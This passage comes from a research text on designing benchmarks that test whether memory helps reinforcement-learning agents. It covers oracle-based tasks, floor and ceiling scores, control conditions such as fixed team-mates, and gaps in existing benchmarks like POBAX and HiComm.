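The tasks must reward memory, and agents must not be able to replace it with a convention or a signal left in the environment. Pritz and Leung built one such task, in which agents search for the treasure that carries a reward. An oracle in one corner reveals the right location for a single step, so an agent has to remember it while travelling to the treasure. Tests should also include blind agents and agents that know only the step number, because a high score from either would show that the task has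 a shortcut.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring a floor and a ceiling for an agent's score. In the paper's version of the game Battleship, the floor is the score of an agent that sees only whether its last shot hit, and a realistic ceiling is the score of an agent that sees a record of all its shots. An agent that also sees the ships gives an upper bound that memory may never reach. A large gap between the floor and the ceiling shows that memory can improve the score.

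A recurrent agent with full information is also a useful control. In several robot-control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with incomplete observations did better than memoryless agents that saw everything, so recurrence must have helped in some way other than recovering hidden information. They also found that network width and the number of parallel environments affected the results. These should therefore be the same for every method, as should parameter sharing.

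Team experiments should also train each method with team-mates whose policies stay fixed. If memory helps as much with fixed team-mates as with learning ones, the benefit comes from handling hidden information, not from tracking changes in team-mates' behaviour.

Recent benchmarks include parts of this design. Tao and colleagues' suite, POBAX, measures floors and ceilings, but only for single agents. *HiComm* (2026) compares agents with partial and full observations in cyber-defence, SMACv2 and football, but trains them only with IPPO and MAPPO. *MASBench* (2026) includes a cooperative grid world where memory matters, but its agents are language models and it does not compare the two training families. Both PPO methods and PQN-VDN have been tested on the survival game ALEM, but its agents receive individual rewards by default. None of the four compares matched versions of both families, with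 and without memory, under a shared reward.
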